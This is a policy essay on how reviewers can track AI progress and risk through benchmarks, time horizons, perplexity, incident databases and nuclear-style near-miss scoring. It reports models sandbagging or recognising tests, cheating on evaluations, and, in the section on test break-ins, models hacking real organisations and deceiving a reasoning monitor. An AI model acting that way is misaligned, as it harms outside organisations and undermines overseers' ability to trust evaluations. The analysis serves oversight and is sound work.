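A rise from 50% to 73% is a gain of 0.99 in ability, and a rise from 95% to 98% is a gain of 0.95. The gains are about equal, but most readers would call the first a breakthrough and ignore the second.

They would also have a statistical reason to ignore it. On a 100-question test, the difference between scores of 95% and 98% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so a three-point lead could easily be due to chance. The difference between 50% and 73% has a standard error of 6.7 points, well below the 23-point lead. With 1,000 questions, the three-point lead would become clear, because its standard error falls to 0.8 points.

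Errors in the answer key make scores near the top of the scale even less informative. If 3% of the questions have a wrong official answer, a perfect model scores 97%, and a model that scores 99% has probably seen the answer key.

Scores on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, came close to the maximum in under two years. The UN panel puts the best score at the start of 2025 at 19%. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts it at 94% by September 2026. That is a gain of 4.2 on the logistic scale. A second gain of that size would take the score to 99.9%, so a review that tracked the percentage would report 75 points of progress followed by about six.

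AI systems often saturate the tests used to measure them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of whether AI systems can reproduce published research results. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later.

### How many tests have worn out

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) examines 60 widely used text benchmarks. It calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell the models apart reliably and are near the highest any model has achieved. If the scores are close together but low, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better generation of models may spread them out again.

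The saturation index is e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is 1 when the top five models have the same score and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The total of 29 is uncertain, partly because it depends on how the index treats test size. If the best model scores 96% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 94%, the usual formula gives a standard error of about one point. The index is then roughly 0.01, meaning the test still separates the models well. But Akhtar and colleagues count a 1,000-question test as if it had only about 32 questions, the square root of 1,000, so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. This raises the standard error to 5.5 points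 and the index to 0.87, which they class as high saturation. With the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, though their order from least to most saturated barely changed. The index also measures only how close the scores are, so some of the 29 may have stagnated at a low level.

A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. That difference could be due to chance, but the 43% figure is a concern for anyone planning a review. A government that picked one new benchmark today would have perhaps a two-in-five chance of finding it saturated at a review two years later.

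Keeping the questions secret did not seem to slow saturation, though the evidence is thin because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Tests written by experts held up better than others of the same age. Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular updates and retirement rules that designers write at the start. They also point out that saturation can be good news, since it may mean that AI has mastered the task.

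Refreshing a test with new questions is enough for a developer to compare this month's models. To measure a ten-year trend, someone also has to work out how much harder or easier the new questions are than the old ones.

### Measuring ability in hours

The nonprofit METR avoids the 100% ceiling by reporting a length of time. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it is expected to complete half the time.

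METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure, which uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI system then attempts each task six times. Staff look for runs in which it cheated and correct the scores. They fit a logistic curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time, and find the human time at which that chance is 50%.

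Suppose a model succeeds at nearly all ten-minute tasks, 70% of two-hour tasks and 30% of eight-hour tasks. A curve fitted to these results crosses 50% at about four hours, which is the model's horizon. METR can add harder tasks next year and still report the horizon in hours.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them several times faster. It doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything that takes people four hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals who are timed start without any background on the project, so a better comparison is a new hire in the first week. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the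 horizons there are quite different.

METR long estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an enlarged task set that METR released in January 2026, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months. That is slightly faster than the UN panel's range of four to seven months. The analysis forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) takes up a sizable share of developers' computing budgets.

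The newest points on the curve are the least certain. In February 2026, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as the newsletter Understanding AI pointed out. At the UN panel's doubling times, an interval that wide covers 15 to 26 months of progress. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and failed too few to show where its limit lies. In May, METR gave an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours and noted that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

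METR (2026) found that leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, though it made little difference to other models. Correcting errors in the human times might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no cut to 60%. These errors have a larger effect as models approach the end of the task set, so they also distort the doubling time, which an error that affected every model equally would leave unchanged.

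METR has responded by adding longer tasks, but models are catching up with them quickly. The original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated by February, a month after its release.

Longer tasks also cost much more to calibrate. In the invented review cycle, AI systems had a 640-hour horizon by 2030. If three people attempted each of 20 tasks of that length, the testers would have to pay for 38,400 hours of skilled work, more than 18 years of full-time employment for one person. Each attempt would take 16 weeks of full-time work. METR already uses experts' guesses where it lacks reliable human times, and it would have to do so more often.

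### One scale for many tests

Exam boards face a similar problem when students sit different papers in different years. They solve it with item response theory, which uses the results of students who took more than one paper to estimate how hard each paper was. The research group Epoch AI applies this method to AI models in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability.

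Suppose two tests have the same slope. Model A scores 90% on the old test, so its ability is 2.2 above that test's difficulty. It scores 27% on the new test, so its ability is 1.0 below that test's difficulty. The new test is therefore 3.2 harder than the old one. Model B comes out a year later and takes only the new test. It scores 73%, which puts its ability 1.0 above the new test's difficulty and 4.2 above the old test's. Model B's ability is therefore 2.0 higher than Model A's. On the old test, Model B would have scored 98.5%, compared with Model A's 90%.

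Model A's scores on both tests link them. Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks this way, so its index can continue after any one of them saturates. A new benchmark can be added as long as enough models have been scored on both it and the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also suggests using the index to detect sudden accelerations, such as those AI systems might cause by automating AI research.

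The index has already shown one acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, with the change coming around April 2024. The acceleration coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning.

Tracking only the best score can still mislead, because different companies hold it at different times. In November 2026 a pseudonymous writer broke the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's rate of improvement about doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company accelerated once, but anyone who followed only the leader could think that the whole field had accelerated twice. nostalgebraist suspects that the same change in training, made at different times, caused both accelerations. If so, the second isn't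 good evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, though many people have read it that way.

The index has weaknesses of its own. Its scores have no unit, and Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ministers will understand "a day's work" more easily than "150". The method also assumes that a single ability explains results on every test, although some tests are trivial for people and hard for models. If one model is better at coding and another at mathematics, their ranking depends partly on how many coding and mathematics tests the index includes.

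Adding tests can also change earlier estimates. All the results go into the same calculation, so tests added in 2028 can shift the estimate for a 2024 model even if the model itself hasn't changed. Each review would have to publish a fixed version of its estimates along with the recalculated history.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

The index and the time horizon both depend on somebody writing tasks that the best models fail. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure without that problem.

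Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. Later training, including reinforcement learning, teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model typically gives the true next token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, and if that probability rises to one half, its perplexity falls to 2. Researchers mostly use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

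Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in AI comes mainly from better prediction, and published OpenAI's own figures. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68–0.7, but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, then called on AI companies to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

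Prediction error on text is useful for a review because any large body of fresh text can serve as the test. The error cannot reach zero, since nobody can predict every word someone else will write, but nobody knows how low it can go.

Perplexity's main weakness is that it measures only pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's published curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss began to fall substantially again only with GPT-5.3, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A review that relied on perplexity would have reported near-stagnation in the years when reasoning models appeared.

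In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download and found that, among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores did overall (confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for closed models, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

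Anthropic replied on 4 December, when its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) objects to basing a limit on loss, because loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The paper argues that such a limit would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which is harder to align with what people want.

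*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming. A company could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would then assign the first Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, however capable it was. Auditors would notice that, but subtler versions could be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. Larsen and colleagues still think a cap would be worth having, with a reasonable third party to judge it.

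Even honestly reported loss figures can't be compared directly between companies, because their software splits text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,700, the first company reports a loss of 1.0 per token and the second reports 0.76. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to any fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion if both companies used the same text.

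Goodhart's law applies here too, because a company has much less reason to inflate its model's perplexity if the figure is only reported than if it is used to slow AI development. So governments may have to choose between keeping perplexity a good indicator and using it to slow development.

### When the model recognises the test

Every measure that relies on a finished model's behaviour has another problem. The model may be able to tell that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently than it would in real use. It might also deliberately underperform, which researchers often call sandbagging, for instance if a high score on a dangerous skill would lead its developer to restrict it. The United Nations panel warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results that favour their continued operation.

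The damage to a trend depends on whether the underperformance is constant. In this invented example, the true horizon doubles every six months:

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True horizon (hours) | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Measured, if models always hold back 30% | 7 | 14 | 28 | 56 |
| Measured, if models hold back 0%, 10%, 30%, then 60% | 10 | 18 | 28 | 32 |

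Every figure in the middle row is too low, but the doubling time is right. In the bottom row, growth seems to have almost stopped. If testers then found a way to bring out the models' full ability, the next reading would be 160 hours, five times the last one, and governments would hear of explosive growth when the growth had been steady.

Reward hacking pushes scores the other way, unless testers catch it.

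Testers have some defences against underperformance. When METR examined GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, though it found many cases of cheating (METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025*). It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist on whether anything might make the results misleading. But written reasoning can become less informative by accident, as it did in the Google training run in which a misplaced penalty taught a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of tests and the main methods of auditing them to get worse.

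Perplexity is probably less exposed, since a model fresh from pretraining only predicts text and hasn't learned to pursue a goal. If perplexity kept falling while capability test scores levelled off, reviewers would have reason to suspect the tests.

### What a review could keep for ten years

The time horizon is the easiest series to explain but is unlikely to last ten years. If horizons keep doubling every four to seven months from 16 hours in May 2026, they will reach 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, between late 2028 and mid-2030. After that, a person would need more than a year to attempt a typical task, and the tasks would be out of date before anyone had finished timing them. If progress slows, the series will last longer. A review that adopted the series in 2028 should announce in advance when the series will end, or a missing figure will look like an attempt to hide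 bad news.

The combined index has a better chance, because its method allows tests to be replaced. It still needs people who can write questions that the best models get wrong and check the answers, which will be hard in any field where models overtake the experts. Perplexity can be measured without such questions, but it covers only part of a model's capability.

| Series | Likely life | Main cost | Most likely error |
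|---|---|---|---|
| Score on one test | Two or three years | Low | Progress seems to stop near 100% |
| Time horizon | Until tasks take people months | Thousands of hours of skilled work for each new set of tasks | Wide uncertainty about the newest models |
| Combined index | Ten years, if new tests keep coming | Running older models on every new test | Past scores shift when tests change |
| Perplexity on a shared text | Ten years, unless it nears its floor | Access to models before their later training | Gains from reinforcement learning are missing |

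A stocktake could sensibly use the combined index as its main series, alongside perplexity, and add time horizons for as long as the tasks remain hard enough to measure new models. The cost is modest by the standards of AI companies. Getting access is harder, because a secretariat would need each company to let testers run an unfinished model on a secret text, and companies treat those results as commercial secrets.

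Companies could also report what AI already does for them instead of its test scores. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of its AI research AI itself performs, and Lorica thinks this deserves at least as much attention as test scores. This share wouldn't saturate the way test scores do until it neared 100%, but outsiders can't easily confirm it. When METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

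The combined index also depends on access to old models, because testers must run some of the same models on a 2028 test and a 2030 test to link the two. Companies regularly withdraw models they no longer sell, so governments could ask developers now to keep a few retired models available for testing. Models that anyone can download would fill some of the gaps, but they trail the best closed models, so links based only on them would fail first for the most capable models.

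## Do incident counts warn of catastrophe in time?

Tests measure what AI models can do. To learn how often the models cause harm, a review would have to count incidents, as several databases already do. A rising count is hard to interpret, but relying on a low one may be more dangerous, because an industry can have few accidents until its worst one.

Engineers in older industries deal with this by using two kinds of measure. A lagging indicator measures past harm, such as the number of workers injured last year. A leading indicator tends to move before harm occurs, such as the share of safety inspections that are overdue. The oil industry learned the difference at a refinery with a low injury rate.

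### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while starting up a unit. The liquid shot out of a stack and caught fire, causing explosions that killed 15 people and injured 180. Eight months earlier, the refinery's managers had told the head of BP's refining business that the site had its "best ever" injury rate.

Injury rates mostly reflect small accidents such as falls, which have little to do with whether a tower will overflow. Other figures were getting worse. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report on the disaster, states that leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. Over the same period, the share of process-safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95% to 79%. The manager responsible said the share had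 fallen since BP stopped counting it towards bonuses in 2003.

BP's executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. That rate was the wrong indicator of the risk of a catastrophe.

There had also been near misses. In more than three quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen higher than the instrument could measure. The venting system had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three were not in any BP database, and BP investigated only two as safety incidents. According to one of the refinery's own plans, staff were not reporting every incident "in fear of consequences".

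The CSB asked the industry to develop indicators for this kind of danger, and the American Petroleum Institute published a standard, API RP 754, in 2010. It has four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases of dangerous material, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 covers occasions when a plant came close to a release or had to rely on its safety systems, and Tier 4 covers whether staff keep up with work such as maintenance and training. According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, the first two tiers are suitable for national public reporting, and the other two are for use inside a plant. Since 2021 the standard has required companies to weight events by severity.

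The CSB classes near misses as lagging indicators because they show that a safeguard has already failed. But a near miss can also be a leading indicator of an explosion, since whether an indicator leads or lags depends on which harm it is meant to predict. Similarly, an AI model that breaks into a company's computers has already done some harm, but the break-in may also be an early sign of something much worse.

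### What a clean record proves

About four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an AI catastrophe, and we can calculate how much reassurance that record justifies.

If the chance of a catastrophe is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. After four years without a catastrophe, the highest value they would not reject is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. If the yearly chance were 50%, four years would still pass without a catastrophe one time in 16.

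| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly probability still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The 53% shows how little four quiet years can rule out. It is not an estimate of the risk, since a probability of one in a million fits the record even better. Suppose a minister thinks a yearly risk of 1% and one of 10% are equally plausible. The chance of four quiet years is 96% in the first case and 66% in the second, so the minister's confidence in the lower figure should rise only from 50% to 59%.

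The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year. The AI models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2022, so the early years provide even less evidence about the current danger.

Near misses are more informative than catastrophes because there are more of them. Suppose near misses rise from 20 a year to 40 while the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from 1% to 2%. The increase in near misses is 2.6 times its standard error, so a reviewer would probably notice it within a year. Even at the higher rate, the first catastrophe would take 50 years on average to occur.

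But this works only if near misses stay equally serious. If the extra 20 are trivial events that went unreported until a new form was introduced, the count doubles even though the danger hasn't changed.

### How nuclear regulators score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) solves this by scoring each near miss. It created its Accident Sequence Precursor Program after investigators of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident concluded that the industry had to study its operating experience systematically. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the procedure.

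Nuclear plants must report certain events, such as the failure of safety equipment. A contractor screens 100 to 200 of these reports a year and drops about 85% of them. For the rest, NRC analysts can use a computer model of the plant that contains the combinations of failures that would damage the reactor core and the probability of each. They enter what went wrong and calculate the chance that the other failures needed to damage the core would have happened too, which is called the conditional core damage probability.

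In a simplified example with invented figures, a reactor that loses outside power has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 50, and a steam-driven pump that fails one time in 20. Any one of the three can keep the core cool. If the power goes out, the chance that all three fail is 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 50,000. If one generator is out for maintenance, the chance rises to 1/50 × 1/20, or one in 1,000. If the power comes back both times and nobody is hurt, a raw count would treat the two outages as identical, although the second was 50 times as likely to leave the core without cooling.

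The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 1996, the Catawba 2 reactor lost outside power during a storm while an emergency generator was out for maintenance, and the event scored two in 1,000. Analysts can also score a hidden fault that never led to an accident by calculating how much it raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant found several such faults, including damage to the reactor vessel head. Together, the faults scored six in 1,000.

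Scoring precursors by risk gives quite a different picture from counting them. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), nuclear plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, and the NRC identified ten precursors that year. There were 74 over the past decade, the lowest ten-year total since the programme began. Two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk from all of them, but less than 3% of the count.

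### What the AI databases count

AI has no equivalent of the NRC's reports or its plant models. Most public data on AI incidents come from the news.

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a nonprofit project. Volunteers submit media reports, and editors group them into incidents, which can involve alleged as well as proven harms. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which compared these incidents with the risks that developers describe, found 869 incidents based on 4,406 reports in January 2025. By the end of July 2026, the database's incident numbering had reached 1618.

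The database has been adding entries faster. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed 101 new entries for August to October 2025, and the next roundup listed 108. The numbering implies another 109 for February to April 2026, and the latest roundup listed 148 for May to July. But in that roundup Atherton, an editor at the database, warns against reading clusters of entries as a measure of how often harm occurs. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed some election fakes there and then searched back through the local press. Other entries describe events from years earlier, such as a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021.

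The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software instead of volunteers. The software searches the world's news, groups articles about the same event and labels each event as an incident or a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm. In November 2026 the monitor contained about 18,935 events, more than ten times as many as AIID. Recent entries included Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. The software counted 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident.

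The OECD's total can also fall. Its page showed about 17,629 entries when the newest was dated 14 September 2026, and about 17,048 when the newest was dated 16 September.

Researchers at MIT run a third tracker, but it isn't an independent count. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), it uses language models to sort AIID's incidents by type and severity. If a government saw both trackers rise together, it would be seeing the same news stories counted twice.

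These databases also define incidents differently. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that the OECD found wide variation among databases and regulations on whether near misses count and whether someone must have been harmed.

### Why the counts rise

Incident reports in AIID rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had passed 2024's by October (Booth 2026, in *Time*). Part of that rise must come from growing use of AI. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues 2026) separates three causes that a raw count combines: how often people report an incident, how much people use AI, and how often each use leads to harm.

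Suppose AI harms someone once in every million uses, and that this rate never changes. People use it a billion times in the first year and two billion times in the second, so the number of harms rises from 1,000 to 2,000. Journalists report 10% of them in the first year and 15% in the second. The database therefore gains 100 new incidents in the first year and 300 in the second, although AI has become no more dangerous per use.

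Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a precise question, such as how many conversations of a certain kind ended in a certain harm in a given year. Analysts then estimate trends in harm and in use separately. If both are rising but harm is rising faster, the problem is escalating. If use is rising faster, existing safeguards may be working. When the data can't support even a rough estimate, analysts should say so and leave the question unclassified. Reviewers under pressure to publish a number might find this hard.

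Their own example shows how fragile the numbers are. They searched AIID for chatbots that had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with American users. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the increase probably comes from three entries that each cover many people, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Recorded harm can therefore rise several thousandfold because one company publishes such a statement, while companies that publish nothing add nothing to the estimate.

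The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news even as they get more media attention. This suggests press coverage explains some of the growth in incident counts. But the falling share doesn't show that AI is getting safer, because it would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices.

### Legal duties to report

Mandatory reporting would remove some of these problems, because a regulator would no longer depend on what journalists find interesting, but the reporting duties so far are narrow.

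The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide or use "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report theirs to the EU's AI Office instead. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports.

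California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in 2027. Both apply to only a handful of developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, and it counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Developers generally have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A yearly count of such reports could stay at zero for decades, and four years of zeros would again be compatible with a yearly probability of 53%.

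As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required or encouraged AI-specific incident reports. Australia may be next. After an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June, Australia's prime minister announced in November that a regulator will require rapid incident reporting, according to the OECD's monitor.

If more countries pass such laws, their reports will need a common format. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), investigators need logs of what the AI system did, details of the system, and information about the tools it could use, all of which news-based databases lack. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) proposes a format for incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, with mandatory fields on how the agent failed. AIID has only optional fields on causes and autonomy, and the OECD's monitor has no explicit fields for either.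 The proposed format is still far from an international standard, but it would make reports comparable.

### Break-ins during tests

Some of the most informative AI incidents of 2026 would probably have fallen outside California's definition. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of outside organisations. It disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed.

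In each case, the model was taking part in a hacking exercise built by an outside company. It was instructed to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

| | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it did | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Broke into a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, in four separate runs | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |
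| Did it recognise that the target was real? | It saw strong evidence but kept insisting that it was in a simulation | Yes, but it assumed the company was part of the exercise | Yes, late in the run |
| Did it stop by itself? | No | No | Yes, but it carried on in most re-runs |

The AI Incident Database recorded the Mythos 5 case as Incident 1628, with 16 news reports attached, and dated it 30 July, the day Anthropic disclosed it. A raw count gives it the same weight as Incident 1503, in which a name-reading system skipped graduates at an Arizona college's commencement. The invented indicator that counts only deaths, injuries and losses above a set sum would probably have left the case out.

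Scoring a near miss would record details that an incident count leaves out, starting with which barriers failed. The isolation of the test environment had failed, and nobody was monitoring the runs closely enough to notice. Anthropic had deliberately left off the safeguards it ships with its public models, as developers usually do in such tests. The only barrier left on Anthropic's side was the model's own judgement, which failed in the first two cases in the table and worked, but only late, in the third.

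The record would also cover how easily the same thing could happen again. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the Mythos 5 scenario and found that the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. For two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30%. Anthropic also found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour and that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents.

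These results allow a rough nuclear-style score. Suppose a test environment is accidentally open to the internet and a monitor misses one harmful attempt in ten (an invented figure). The chance of a harmful action getting through would be 8% (0.8 × 0.1) for a model like Mythos 5 and 3% for the newer ones. Without a monitor, the chances would be 80% and 30%. The risk from a single misconfiguration therefore depends heavily on the model and on what other safeguards are in place.

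Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the barriers fail independently, which may not be true here. Anthropic tested another kind of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after a run. It would have caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation also misled the monitor. The same faulty reasoning defeated both barriers, so the true chance was much closer to 80% than to 8%. Nuclear analysts call this a common-cause failure and look for it when one fault could disable two backup systems at once.

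### Can anyone score an AI near miss?

Critics of the nuclear comparison can object that AI has no fault model. Reactor engineers know they are trying to prevent damage to the core. They can list the main ways it could happen and estimate how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Nobody has such a list for AI catastrophes or a failure rate for a model's judgement, and developers replace their models within months. People also cause many AI harms on purpose. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker classified 51% of reported incidents as intentional. Attackers look for the weakest barrier, so past failure rates may be a poor guide to the next attack.

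The objection rules out a single probability of catastrophe for each AI incident, at least for now, but particular kinds of accident can still be scored. In a break-in during a test, reviewers can list the barriers, and developers can re-run the scenario to see how often each one fails. Anthropic did this within weeks. The results are uncertain because the re-runs were simulations, and the newer models acted only after stating that they were in a simulation. Even so, the results are much more informative than a count of four incidents.

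The NRC's models are also incomplete. Most of its plant models leave out fires and floods that start inside the plant, and its analysts judge those risks from whatever other evidence exists. One of the programme's stated aims is to improve the models with lessons from each near miss. Nuclear regulators therefore built part of their fault model by studying near misses, and AI reviewers could start the same way.

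A review could start by reporting, for each serious incident, how many barriers existed, how many failed and whether the last one held by design or by luck. This is simpler than estimating a probability. Two groups could check each other's scores, because first impressions can be wrong. In July, Anthropic called its three incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. METR is now investigating independently.

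Scoring cannot help with a disaster that no smaller failure precedes, or with a near miss that nobody finds. Claude models had been getting into outside systems since January 2026, but a count of such incidents at Anthropic would have been zero until the company began searching in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. Neither of the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed anything.

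A review could guard against such false zeros by asking developers how many test runs they searched and how. The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After the fourth incident came to light, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of activities and found no other case as severe. These searches make the low count informative, whereas a report of no incidents from a developer that had searched nothing would tell governments very little.

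## What counts of safeguards, institutes and computing power show

The remaining three kinds of indicator count what people have built around AI systems: companies' safety plans, public bodies that test models, and the machines that supply the computing power. They don't measure the systems themselves or the harm those systems do. A secretariat with a small budget could collect much of this data from public sources, but it would be harder to decide what a higher number means.

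### Counting safety frameworks

Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. The figure for 2026 seems to be six so far. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which set out to collect every public version of these documents, lists new versions issued that year by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI as of September. The total number of companies with a framework was 12 in December 2025, by METR's count, and 12 again in September 2026. Neither count measures whether companies have become more careful. The yearly count can fall, for example, because a company whose plan was sound in 2025 has no need to rewrite it in 2026.

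Counting documents gives a third picture. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's framework for 2026, from 3.0 in February to 3.4. Zhu found nine cases over the years in which a company changed the text of its framework without giving it a new version number. A review that counted numbered versions would include Anthropic five times for 2026 and miss the unnumbered changes.

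Even the total of 12 depends on what counts as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* distinguishes two of the eight Seoul signatories counted as having no framework from the other six. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. A secretariat using a looser definition would have included both, for a total of 14.

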